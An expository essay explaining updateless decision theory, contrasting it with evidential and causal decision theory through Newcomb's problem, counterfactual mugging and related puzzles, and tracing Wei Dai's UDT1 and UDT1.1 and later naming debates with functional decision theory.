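# Updateless decision theory: what the name means, and how to make evidential decision theory updateless

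## Evidential decision theory, updating and the test problems

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. In the standard theories, the agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed, then takes the option that looks best by the updated beliefs. In updateless decision theory, the agent skips the update and chooses what to do after an observation using the probabilities it had before the observation.

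Wei Dai first described an updateless decision theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum. Writers have since used the name for Dai's own algorithm, for a family of similar theories, and for the property of choosing without updating. This section explains that property, and why someone might want it, using evidential decision theory, which lacks it, and a few problems in which agents lose money by updating.

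### Acts, policies and priors

An act is something the agent can do when it makes a choice, and an observation is the information it receives before acting. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every possible observation. For example, "take an umbrella" is an act, while "take an umbrella if the sky is grey and leave it at home if the sky is clear" is a policy, which specifies what to do under a clear sky even if the agent sees a grey one. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and in the money problems below one dollar counts as one unit. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

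The prior is the set of probabilities the agent held before the observations in question. Updating means replacing those probabilities by the ones conditional on what the agent has observed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the process as starting from a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with the observed facts. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

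P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e),

where the bar reads "given". Take a fair coin. The prior gives heads and tails one half each. An agent that sees tails moves to probability 1 for tails and 0 for heads, and from then on the worlds in which the coin landed heads contribute nothing to any expected utility it computes. A theory that evaluates acts after this step is updateful; a theory that evaluates acts or policies by the prior is updateless.

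### Two ways of scoring an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the option on which, taken as evidence, expected utility is highest. Having observed x, the agent picks the act a that maximises

E[U | act = a, observation = x],

where E stands for expectation and U for utility. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give essentially this formula. The act and the observation sit side by side behind the bar. The agent supposes that it learns it will do a, adds this to what it has already seen, and works out how good a world it should then expect. Hence the label "news value" for the quantity: the best act is the one that would be the best news.

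Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who thinks she has a 90% chance of passing an exam if she studies and a 20% chance if she has fun instead. Without fun, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8; with fun, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. The news value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The calculation uses the probability of each outcome given each act, and has no term for what causes what.

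Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its formula differs by one operator:

E[U | do(act = a), observation = x].

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain it as surgery on the agent's model of the world. The agent sets the act to a and recomputes the probabilities of everything causally downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged. If studying causes passing, and that accounts for the whole correlation, both theories give the student the same numbers. They differ only where an act correlates with something it does not cause.

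CDT and EDT treat updating the same way. The term "observation = x" appears in both formulas, so before comparing their options, agents of both kinds rule out the worlds that conflict with what they have seen.

A probability conditional on something impossible is undefined, so an EDT agent cannot compute the news value of an act it is certain not to perform. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain it will take the $1. The EDT formula gives it no value for taking the $100, so it has no alternative to compare and takes the $1. Test problems for EDT therefore usually leave the agent some doubt about which act it will perform and about the accuracy of anyone who predicts it.

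### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing. She has already made her prediction and left.

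For an EDT agent, one-boxing is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the two news values are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the higher figure as $999,000 in one place.) A CDT agent reasons that the contents of box B were settled in the past, so its choice cannot change them. Let p be its probability that box B is full. The "do" operator does not change p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

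Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years and, as Schwarz notes, no consensus is in sight. One-boxers point out that people who one-box nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers reply by imagining a friend who has looked inside box B and will signal which choice pays more. She will signal "both" whatever she saw, so the agent might as well take both boxes without waiting for her signal.

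Two-boxers object that an act can be good news without producing good results, and this objection also applies to problems without a predictor. Schwarz imagines someone who believes that smoking is harmless in itself but that a single gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. This person's probability of cancer is 0.8 if they smoke and 0.2 if they do not, with a utility of −10 for cancer and +1 for the pleasure of smoking. The news value of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2, so the EDT formula favours abstaining, even though the person believes that abstaining does not prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also criticise EDT, consider this example badly confused because it requires an agent that does not know its own desires, and they advise philosophers to drop it.

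Unlike that dispute, an exercise that Schwarz sets his readers depends on updating. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays her £100,000. An EDT agent pays, giving up a large sum to avoid learning something true and relevant. In the dollar figures above, if the agent stays ignorant it will one-box, and it can expect $990,000 less the $100,000 fee, which is $890,000. If it learns the contents it will take both boxes, because only the extra $1,000 then depends on its choice. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent can expect only $11,000.

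### Transparent Newcomb

Gary Drescher's 2006 variant builds the unwelcome information into the problem by making both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take box B alone *upon seeing that it is full*. The agent sees the million in box B before choosing.

Conditional on that observation, the EDT formula gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so the EDT agent takes both. In the opaque case, the act was evidence about the money because "I one-box" made "she predicted one-boxing" likely, which in turn made "box B is full" likely. Here the agent already conditions on "box B is full". MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem as a graph in which the act and the payoff connect along two routes, one direct and one through the prediction, and conditioning on the prediction blocks the second route.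 The act is still evidence, but only about the predictor. If the agent supposes that it will take both boxes, it concludes that she has made one of her rare mistakes, not that box B is empty.

This works only if the predictor is fallible. With a perfect predictor, seeing a full box and taking both boxes would be impossible, so the news value of two-boxing would be undefined. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* therefore stipulates that the next prediction might be wrong.

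A predictor can follow the same reasoning, so an EDT agent seldom sees a full box B. CDT agents, like EDT agents, take both boxes once they see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that both kinds of agent would bind themselves to one-boxing if they had advance notice of the problem. Schwarz reports on his blog that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning supported one-boxing with transparent boxes too. He concluded that few of them were evidential decision theorists.

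The same problem can arise without boxes. In the hitchhiker problem, which goes back to Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert and a driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safe in the city, paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000, so an EDT agent keeps the money. An EDT agent that can foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems as equivalent, with the rescue taking the place of the million, but remark that some philosophers feel one should pay the driver and still take both boxes.

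Transparent Newcomb has several versions, and a conclusion about one may be false of another. In some versions, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box, and the rule doesn't specify what the agent sees. Under this rule, she cannot predict every agent correctly. If an agent's policy is to take one box when box B is empty and both when it is full, any prediction she acts on will be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues note that one author deals with this by forbidding such policies. They instead let the prediction depend on the agent's policy, for example by having the predictor predict what the agent would do after one particular observation.

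The predictor could instead fill box B if and only if she expects the agent to take box B alone upon seeing it *empty*, which means giving up $1,000 when there is no other money to take. The policy "one box if full, both if empty" gets the million 99% of the time when she predicts the response to a full box, but forfeits it when she predicts the response to an empty one. From here on, "transparent Newcomb" means the full-box version.

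### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind still gets $1 million. Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a problem in which an agent that gives up money gets nothing in return. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor, usually called Omega on LessWrong, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. Omega had decided to ask the agent for $100 if the coin came up tails, and it did. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

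In Nesov's version, the agent pays on tails and may collect on heads. Other versions swap the two. For example, in the blog post *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018), God asks for $5 on heads and gives $1,000,000 on tails. The discussion below uses Nesov's convention.

Only one observation calls for a decision, namely "tails, and Omega asks for $100", so there are two policies to compare. By the prior, which gives each face one half, they are worth:

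- pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950
- refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Now suppose the agent sees that the coin landed tails and updates. This rules out the heads worlds, the only ones in which it could receive the $10,000. Conditional on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so an EDT agent refuses.

By the prior, paying has a much higher expected value than refusing, so it remains the better policy even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If Omega is correct with probability q, whether the agent would pay or refuse, paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.505.

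Nesov ruled out the obvious ways around the problem. The agent had no warning of the game, so it could not have signed a contract in advance. It will never meet Omega again, so it gains nothing from a reputation for paying. He also asked readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that nobody can justify paying by pointing to a parallel world where it landed the other way and a copy of the agent collects. One reader offered an everyday version under the post. A neighbour buys a $100 lottery ticket on your behalf while you are out, when only two tickets remain and one of them must win $10,000. He picks the losing ticket and asks for his $100 back. Most people feel some inclination to pay him. But other readers objected to two features of the story that Nesov had excluded from his problem. You will go on living next to the neighbour, and the story leaves open whether he would have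 kept the winnings from a friend who would not have repaid him.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more ordinary example with the same structure. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs make honesty his best choice, and he is good at reasoning about how Alice behaves. Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she always hides her card, p is one half and she loses 25 cents. Showing looks better once she has drawn a low card, but if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob infers that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Before the draw, the policy of showing low cards has an expected loss of 50 cents, compared with 25 cents for the policy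 of never showing. Paying 25 cents on a low card corresponds to handing over the $100.

The LessWrong entry on updateless decision theory spells out two assumptions on which the conclusion that an EDT agent refuses to pay Omega depends. First, the agent must treat its decision as correlated with Omega's prediction, which the problem stipulates but EDT does not guarantee. Second, the agent must give no credence to being the simulation Omega runs to predict it. An agent that took that possibility seriously might hand over the $100 even after updating, because its choice could then be what earns the $10,000.

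The same entry describes when each kind of agent would still accept a binding agreement to pay. A CDT agent accepts only until Omega has taken the scan or copy it uses to make its prediction. After that, the agent's decision can no longer cause the prediction, so the agent declines even though it hasn't yet learned how the coin fell. An EDT agent accepts at any time until it learns how the coin fell, because its decision is evidence about the prediction both before and after the scan.

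The EDT agent endorses the policy of paying before it sees the coin, but refuses to pay once it has seen tails, because updating removes the heads worlds, in which the paying policy earns $10,000. Its preferences and decision rule stay the same, its arithmetic is correct, and Omega has told it the truth. Economists know a similar reversal from people who plan in the evening to get up early and switch off the alarm in the morning. In the usual model, such people discount future rewards in a way that changes the relative value of two rewards as their dates approach. The EDT agent, by contrast, values a dollar the same before and after the toss.

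## Wei Dai's algorithm of 2009 and its revision in 2010

An EDT agent would still endorse paying Omega if it kept the heads worlds in its calculation after seeing tails. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) described an algorithm that works this way, combining ideas then circulating on LessWrong with a few of his own. Others later named it updateless decision theory. After Dai found a fault in it and wrote a second version, UDT1.1, he called the first UDT1.

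### Agents and worlds as programs

Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, a string of bits containing all of its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string, Y, which is its decision. In the terms of the previous section, X is the observation and Y is the act.

Dai treats the world as a program too. Running a world program produces the complete history of one way the universe might be. At some points in that history, the program calls S, meaning that it runs S on some input and uses the result. If S returns Y on input X, then every world program that calls S on X receives Y and uses it in its later steps. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y.

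He also counts the wider class of logical consequences. A world program might contain a different piece of code, S′, that always gives the same output as S for the same input. The output of S then determines the output of S′, even though the program never calls S. The link can also be partial. For example, S′ might return only the first bit of what S returns, or agree with S on only some inputs. A predictor such as Omega can affect the calculation through such a link.

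An agent usually cannot trace all of these consequences, because doing so may take too much computation. Dai therefore assumes a subroutine, which he calls the "mathematical intuition", that gives probabilities for how the world programs would run under each possible output. He does not say how this subroutine works.

The designer of a UDT1 agent builds in a list of world programs that the agent cares about, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, and a utility function U. An execution history is the full record of one program's run, and U assigns a number to each list of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, with one history for each program. When the agent receives X, it does the following:

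1. It takes each possible output Y in turn.
2. It uses the mathematical intuition to assign a probability to every list of histories, on the supposition that S returns Y on input X.
3. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that list and adds up the results.
4. It returns the Y with the highest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version of these steps. Write E for a list of histories and M(X, Y, E) for the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. For each X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of returning Y is then

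EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all lists E.

The formula has no separate term for the prior. Dai puts the prior inside the utility function. If the agent's preferences about one world program do not depend on what happens in the others, U splits into a weighted sum,

U(E) = p1 × u1(E1) + p2 × u2(E2) + …,

and the weights p1, p2 and so on act as the prior probabilities of the different worlds. The probabilities in M concern something else, namely how each program would run given the agent's output. Dai also allows utility functions that do not split up like this. An agent might want a certain book to survive in at least one of two programs and see no further gain if it survives in both. No set of weights on the separate programs can express that preference.

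### How the algorithm does without an update

The input X tells the agent which calls to S its output will answer. It does not change the weights on the programs. Some programs will never call S on X and contain nothing else that depends on what S returns on X. Such programs run the same way whatever the agent does, so together they add a constant, C, to the total for every output:

EU_X(Y) = C + (the weighted utilities of the programs that Y affects).

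Adding the same constant to every option doesn't change their order, so the agent can ignore these programs. As Dai points out, it doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

In everyday problems, this gives the same choice as updating. For example, an agent sees a grey sky and decides whether to take an umbrella. In the programs where the sky is clear, nothing calls S on "grey sky", and nothing depends on what S would have returned. An updating agent rules those programs out and divides the remaining weights by their sum. Dividing all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which act is best, so both agents make the same decision.

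They can differ when a program never calls S on X but contains something that depends on what S would output on X. An updating agent discards such a program because the observation contradicts it, while a UDT1 agent keeps it at full weight.

### The counterfactual mugging program

Dai's first example is a program of this kind, a few lines of code for counterfactual mugging with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. The agent's balance starts at $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If it lands tails, the program runs Omega's predictor on S and the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the result is "give $100".

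Suppose that the agent has received the input "heads" and that the predictor is perfect. Its two outputs are worth:

- give $100: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

The agent pays. The gap of $4,950 is the same as in the earlier comparison of policies, because the starting balance adds $100 to both sides. If the agent updated on "heads", it would drop the second term from each line and refuse to pay.

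The earlier threshold of 0.505 was for a predictor that is equally reliable whether the agent would pay or refuse. More generally, let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S returns "give $100" on heads, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Then the values are:

- give $100: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + a × $10,000) = $50 + a × $5,000
- refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + b × $10,000) = $100 + b × $5,000

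Paying is better whenever (a − b) × $5,000 exceeds $50, so UDT1 pays if paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

UDT1's choice here depends on the mathematical intuition, and UDT1 would refuse if the intuition gave a and b the same value. Dai does not write out the predictor's code, and says only that the agent must look inside the predictor and judge how accurate it is. The formula also does not determine whether the dependence between the output and the prediction is evidential or causal.

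### The urn

Dai's second example addresses the possible worry that an agent that never updates cannot learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the world program draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, it calls S on the list of colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. The program then adds to the agent's score the base-2 logarithm of the probability that S gave to the colour drawn. The score for a draw is 0 if the forecast was perfect and far below 0 if it was confidently wrong.

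The ten balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the agent wants the highest average score over all of them. Take the input "red, red". In 806,400 of the orders, the first two balls are red. Only in these does the program call S on that input, so the other orders drop out. The third ball is red in 302,400 of the 806,400 and white in the remaining 504,000. If S returns y, its total score on the third draw is

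302,400 × log(y) + 504,000 × log(1 − y),

which is highest at y = 302,400 / 806,400 = 0.375. This is three red balls out of the eight left in the urn, exactly what Bayes' rule gives. The agent has arrived at the conditional probability by looking for the output with the best consequences across every order, each at its original weight.

Dai prints a sample run in which the first three balls are red, red and white, and the agent's forecasts of red are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375. By the eighth draw all five red balls are gone, so the agent gives red a probability of 0 and loses nothing on the last three balls. The final score is about −7.98, and this method of forecasting earns the same score whatever the order of the balls. An agent that always answered 0.5 would score −10.

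### Two numbered copies

Dai mentions that S could find good forecasts in the urn problem more crudely, by generating many random functions from histories to predictions, calculating each one's average score, and looking for one that does well. This method compares whole functions, each with an answer for every possible history, whereas UDT1 as he defined it compares outputs for one input. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best function, because the algorithm accounts for the logical links between its different runs. In February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, he described an apparent counterexample.

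A world program runs two copies of the agent in separate rooms. One copy receives the input "1" and the other the input "2". Each must return A or B. If they return different letters, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything. Both copies value the total, which is $20 or $0.

For copy 1, returning A is worth $20 times the probability that copy 2 returns B, and returning B is worth $20 times the probability that copy 2 returns A. The intuition might treat the copies' answers as linked, since they run the same code. But the letters are interchangeable, so there is no reason for the link to be stronger for one letter than for the other, and the two options tie. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If their shared code breaks ties by taking the first letter, both return A and get nothing. Treating the answers as independent doesn't help, because if each copy thinks that the other will probably return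 A, both return B.

The difficulty in Dai's problem arises because the copies receive different inputs, and the output on "1" does not determine the output on "2". Suppose instead that both copies receive the same input and choose between two buttons. They get $100 if both press the first, $200 if both press the second, and nothing if they press different buttons. Two runs of the same code on the same input must give the same output, so UDT1 can compare "both press the first" with "both press the second", and it picks the second.

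Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether the example shows a fault in UDT1. One side pointed out that the definition leaves the mathematical intuition open, so a designer can supply one that works. For example, the designer could make copy 1 certain that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 then expects $20 from A and nothing from B, so it returns A. Copy 2 returns B by the same reasoning, and they collect the money. The other side called this cheating, because the designer has worked out the answer and written it into the intuition. The same method could make UDT1 choose any option, including the worst.

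The defence went on to require that the intuition be certain, that it be right about what the agent will get, and that it be right about what would have happened if one copy's output had been changed while the other's stayed the same. None of these conditions specifies which result is best, yet in this problem only two intuitions satisfy them, and the copies win under both. This is a better argument, but the agent still needs a way to settle on one of the two, and nothing in the problem favours either. The critics also held that a mathematical intuition should be a general procedure that starts from the world program, and that such a procedure would give no grounds for certainty about what the other copy does. Their objection seems right to me as far as UDT1's definition goes, because nothing in the algorithm itself produces the coordination.

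### UDT1.1

Dai's revision changes what the agent compares. On receiving X, a UDT1.1 agent puts X aside and goes through every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy. It works out how the world programs would run under each one, finds the best, and only then looks up the output that this policy gives for X. In McAllister's notation, f is a policy and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The value of a policy is

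EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and if f* is the policy with the highest value, the agent returns f*(X). The input no longer appears in the expected utility at all. An agent could do the whole calculation before receiving any input, remember f*, and never compute another expected utility.

The numbered copies have four policies to compare:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
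| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order. Both copies run the same code over the same table, so both select "A on 1, B on 2". Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they get the $20. Each policy specifies both answers, so neither copy has to guess what the other will do. In UDT1, by contrast, a tie-break led both copies to return the same letter.

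The same problem can arise with a single agent. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and asks for A or B. She pays $20 if and only if the agent's answer differs from the one she predicts it would have given had the coin landed the other way. The predicted answer is for a situation that never occurs, but the payoffs have the same structure as before, so an agent that picks one output at a time has the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2017 that, as far as they could tell, the choice between acts and policies matters only in problems with several agents. This example suggests that it matters more widely, unless one counts the agent's responses to heads and tails as two agents.

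Comparing policies takes far more computation than comparing outputs for a single input. With two possible outputs, UDT1 compares two options for the input it has received, while UDT1.1 compares every way of assigning an output to each possible input. If the input consists of ten yes-or-no observations, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. Dai presented even UDT1 as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected a real agent to use a cleverer method.

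Dai acknowledged that the revision also depends on the copies having the same source code and the same preferences. He later posed a harder case, in which two agents are identical except that each cares about its own payoff. Each chooses C or D. If they choose differently, the one that chose D gets 5 and the one that chose C gets 4. If they choose the same, both get 0. Each agent would prefer to be the one that chooses D, so they no longer share a single ranking of policies to maximise, and Dai saw no principled way for them to settle on one of the two good outcomes.

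### The parts Dai left open

Both versions rely on a mathematical intuition that nobody has specified. The intuition has to assign probabilities to mathematical facts the agent has not worked out, which is the problem of logical uncertainty. McAllister notes that the formalism does not even fix how much of the world programs' source code is available to the intuition. Dai was also unsure that maximising expected utility is the right way to handle probabilities of mathematical facts, and called it a temporary placeholder.

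The list of world programs is also left open, and the way someone writes a program can decide the answer. A reader on LessWrong used Newcomb's problem to object that UDT1 gets the one-boxing answer from a choice of world program that already assumes it. In the natural version, the world program runs the predictor on S itself, so the agent's output affects what is in box B, and UDT1 takes one box. But one could instead write two programs that each run the predictor on a fixed piece of code, with the predictor expecting one-boxing in one program and two-boxing in the other. If S's output makes no difference to the fixed code, the contents of box B are settled within each program, and UDT1 takes both boxes. One of the fixed pieces of code may be identical to S. On Dai's account, S's output should then have logical consequences for what that code returns, but a causal decision theorist would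 say that if S had returned something else, the two outputs would have differed.

Dai himself suggested including everything on the list. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai argued that a general decision theory should assume this by default, because nobody can rule it out and an agent might have preferences about mathematical structures in any case. The agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics and an intuition that can handle any part of it.

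That makes the third gap, the utility function, harder to fill. Dai called it a major open problem to translate someone's preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. The 2011 LessWrong post *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* explains that this is difficult partly because we do not know the true physics of our world and cannot easily see how to detect a human, or even a paperclip, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program.

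The post proposes a way around this that uses the universal prior, a probability distribution over all finite strings of bits, defined in terms of all possible computer programs. Some of those programs contain the agent, so its output can affect how probable a given string is. A designer could have the agent maximize the probability of a string that describes the shape of a paperclip. The agent would then have a reason to fill our world with paperclips, even though nobody had told it which program our world is. The post calls the idea scary because well-meaning people might try it with a description of happy brains instead, and many other things that humans value would be lost.

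## What people mean by "updateless decision theory"

Dai's 2009 post combined two ideas, but the name "updateless decision theory" describes only the second. The first is that an agent should decide as if it were choosing its algorithm's output, and should count every consequence of that output. The second is that it should keep its original weights on the different worlds instead of updating them. Some writers have since used "UDT" for both ideas, and some for the second alone. Others have combined the second with a different account of consequences.

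### How the name arose

In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, congratulated Dai on the first idea. Yudkowsky had based his own unpublished theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), on the same idea. A TDT agent also chooses as if it settled the output of a computation, but it updates on its observations first, so it refuses to pay Omega. He admitted that he had no solution to counterfactual mugging. After further thought, he wrote that an argument might force him to accept what he called Dai's "updateless" decision theory.

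Dai replied that Nesov deserved the credit for not updating, and that he himself had only restated the idea more clearly. Nesov thought the idea was hardly new, since it applies ordinary expected utility maximisation to a whole strategy instead of a single decision. Another commenter and a colleague had noticed the same rule about four months before Nesov posted it, but had not written it up, partly because it did not explain how to reason about logical uncertainty. Drescher added that he had argued for keeping the original probabilities of a coin toss in his book *Good and Real*. His example was a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent should give up the $1,000 even though the large box is empty. So several people already had the second idea without Dai's algorithm.

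### Choosing a whole strategy

In another comment that year, Nesov proposed using "UDT" for any theory that chooses a whole strategy, meaning a function from states of knowledge to actions. TDT chooses an action separately in each state of knowledge, so he wrote that it "isn't a UDT" under this definition.

Nesov also called the idea "rather vacuous" by itself. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its way of deciding. An agent that has picked the best complete strategy has nothing to gain by switching, so it is reflectively consistent almost by definition. But the definition does not specify what the agent should prefer or how it can find the best strategy.

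Yudkowsky thought that Dai's theory had more content than this, because a Dai agent can make the right decision when the decision arises, without first fixing a strategy for all time. Nesov agreed that the decisions are local, and said that each computation searches for its part of the best overall solution. Read strictly, though, Nesov's definition in terms of whole strategies excludes UDT1, the algorithm that the name was coined for and the only version that existed at the time, because UDT1 picks an output only for the one input it has received. Only the 2010 revision fits the definition.

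Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* uses the term in the plural for all theories that maximise over policies instead of updating on sense inputs and then selecting an act. According to Arbital, agents that follow these theories pay Omega, resist simple forms of blackmail and refuse bad bargains in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

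The last of these results does not follow from the definition alone. A policy of refusing low offers helps the agent only if the proposer's offer depends on that policy, and an instruction to maximise over policies does not specify how to work out that dependence. Arbital classes these theories as logical decision theories, which include Dai's first idea, that agents choose as if they controlled the output of their algorithm.

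### AlephNeil's simple lesson

In May 2010, LessWrong user AlephNeil published *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*. He thought Dai's post contained a simple lesson that readers could separate from the rest of the theory. The lesson is to skip the update and choose the act, or probability distribution over acts, with the highest unconditional expected utility.

He presented the lesson with game trees. The player moves at some points in a tree, and nature moves at random at others. AlephNeil added a third kind of point, where a "telepathic robot" moves according to the player's strategy, whether or not the player has carried it out yet. Omega and the driver in the hitchhiker problem are both such robots.

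For the hitchhiker, he suggested utilities of 0 for being left in the desert, 10 for a free ride and 9 for a ride that the agent pays for. Suppose that the agent would pay with probability r, and that the driver copies this strategy by stopping with the same probability r. The unconditional expected utility is then

r × [9r + 10(1 − r)] = r(10 − r),

which rises from 0 at r = 0 to 9 at r = 1, so the agent should always pay. An agent that updates on having reached the city drops the first factor. It maximises 10 − r and never pays.

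AlephNeil deliberately left out logical uncertainty because he saw no need for it in explaining UDT. He also covered only single-player problems, in which the agent treats any other people as mechanisms whose behaviour it has to predict. One reader complained that the long post contained only one sentence saying what UDT is. AlephNeil replied that he didn't think there was much more to it, and that he had written the post partly to see whether anyone would correct him.

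A drawback of AlephNeil's version is that the agent can compute an unconditional expected utility only after whoever poses the problem has drawn the tree and decided which points belong to nature and which to a robot. Dai's agent is supposed to discover such dependences itself by examining the world program.

### Evidential conditioning and the dispute over FDT

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a user-edited encyclopedia entry, also identifies two components, which differ slightly from the two in Dai's post. The first is choosing the policy that is best according to the prior. The entry illustrates this with Alice, who threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Under standard game theory, the threat is irrational because once Bob has stolen, carrying it out only leaves Alice even worse off.

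Suppose a theft costs Alice $10 and retaliating costs her another $50, and Bob steals from lenient people with probability 0.9 but from people who retaliate with probability 0.05. Her expected cost is then 0.9 × $10 = $9 if she is lenient and 0.05 × $60 = $3 if she is someone who retaliates, so by the prior she should be someone who retaliates.

The second component is an account of consequences. According to the entry, UDT treats them "in the way EDT does". In the entry, deleting the observation from EDT's formula gives UDT1, which uses E[U | act = a], and replacing acts with policies then gives UDT1.1. On this account, UDT1.1 is EDT applied to policies using the prior. In the formula for UDT1, "act = a" has to mean "responds to this observation with a", because Dai's agent supposes that its algorithm returns a particular output *on the input it received*.

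Other writers treat UDT as closely related to functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. For example, *Anthropic decision theory*, a technical report on choices by agents who are unsure which observer they are, names UDT and FDT together as the general theory behind its proposal.

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger (2021), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why Yudkowsky and Soares had introduced the name "FDT" for the theory they developed at that AI safety organisation. They thought "UDT" was less likely to catch on, and it had come to stand for "a bunch of very different things". Bensinger had even heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place among observers.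 On that view, an agent needs only its decisions and its weights on worlds, and it makes no sense to ask what it should expect to experience.

Bensinger also passed on a reason from Soares, who recalled that Dai did not endorse FDT's emphasis on causal graphs, preferred evidential conditioning under logical uncertainty, and had declined to co-author the FDT paper partly because of this.

The disagreement is about how an agent should reason about an output it will not produce. Suppose its code will return "take one box". A program has only one output for a given input, so "the code returns 'take both'" is logically false, yet the agent has to consider what would happen if it were true in order to compare its options. As the paper presents it, an FDT agent uses a causal graph with a node for its decision function. It sets that node to "take both" and recomputes everything downstream, including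 the prediction. Dai's agent starts from probabilities that leave open what the code returns, and conditions on the statement that it returns "take both".

In Newcomb's problem, both methods lead to one-boxing. They can differ if the output is correlated with something that is not downstream of it in the graph, because conditioning keeps that correlation and intervening removes it.

Dai later confirmed Soares's account and gave his reasons. Conditioning seemed simpler and more elegant to him, and he knew of no compelling argument for the graphs. He granted that evidential versions of UDT have unsolved problems, and he was glad for others to explore the causal style. But he said that he had originally specified UDT by conditioning, so readers who saw his name on the FDT paper would wonder what had changed his mind.

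A designer could build the 2009 algorithm's mathematical intuition either by conditioning or by intervening on a graph. The evidential reading therefore rests on Dai's later statements.

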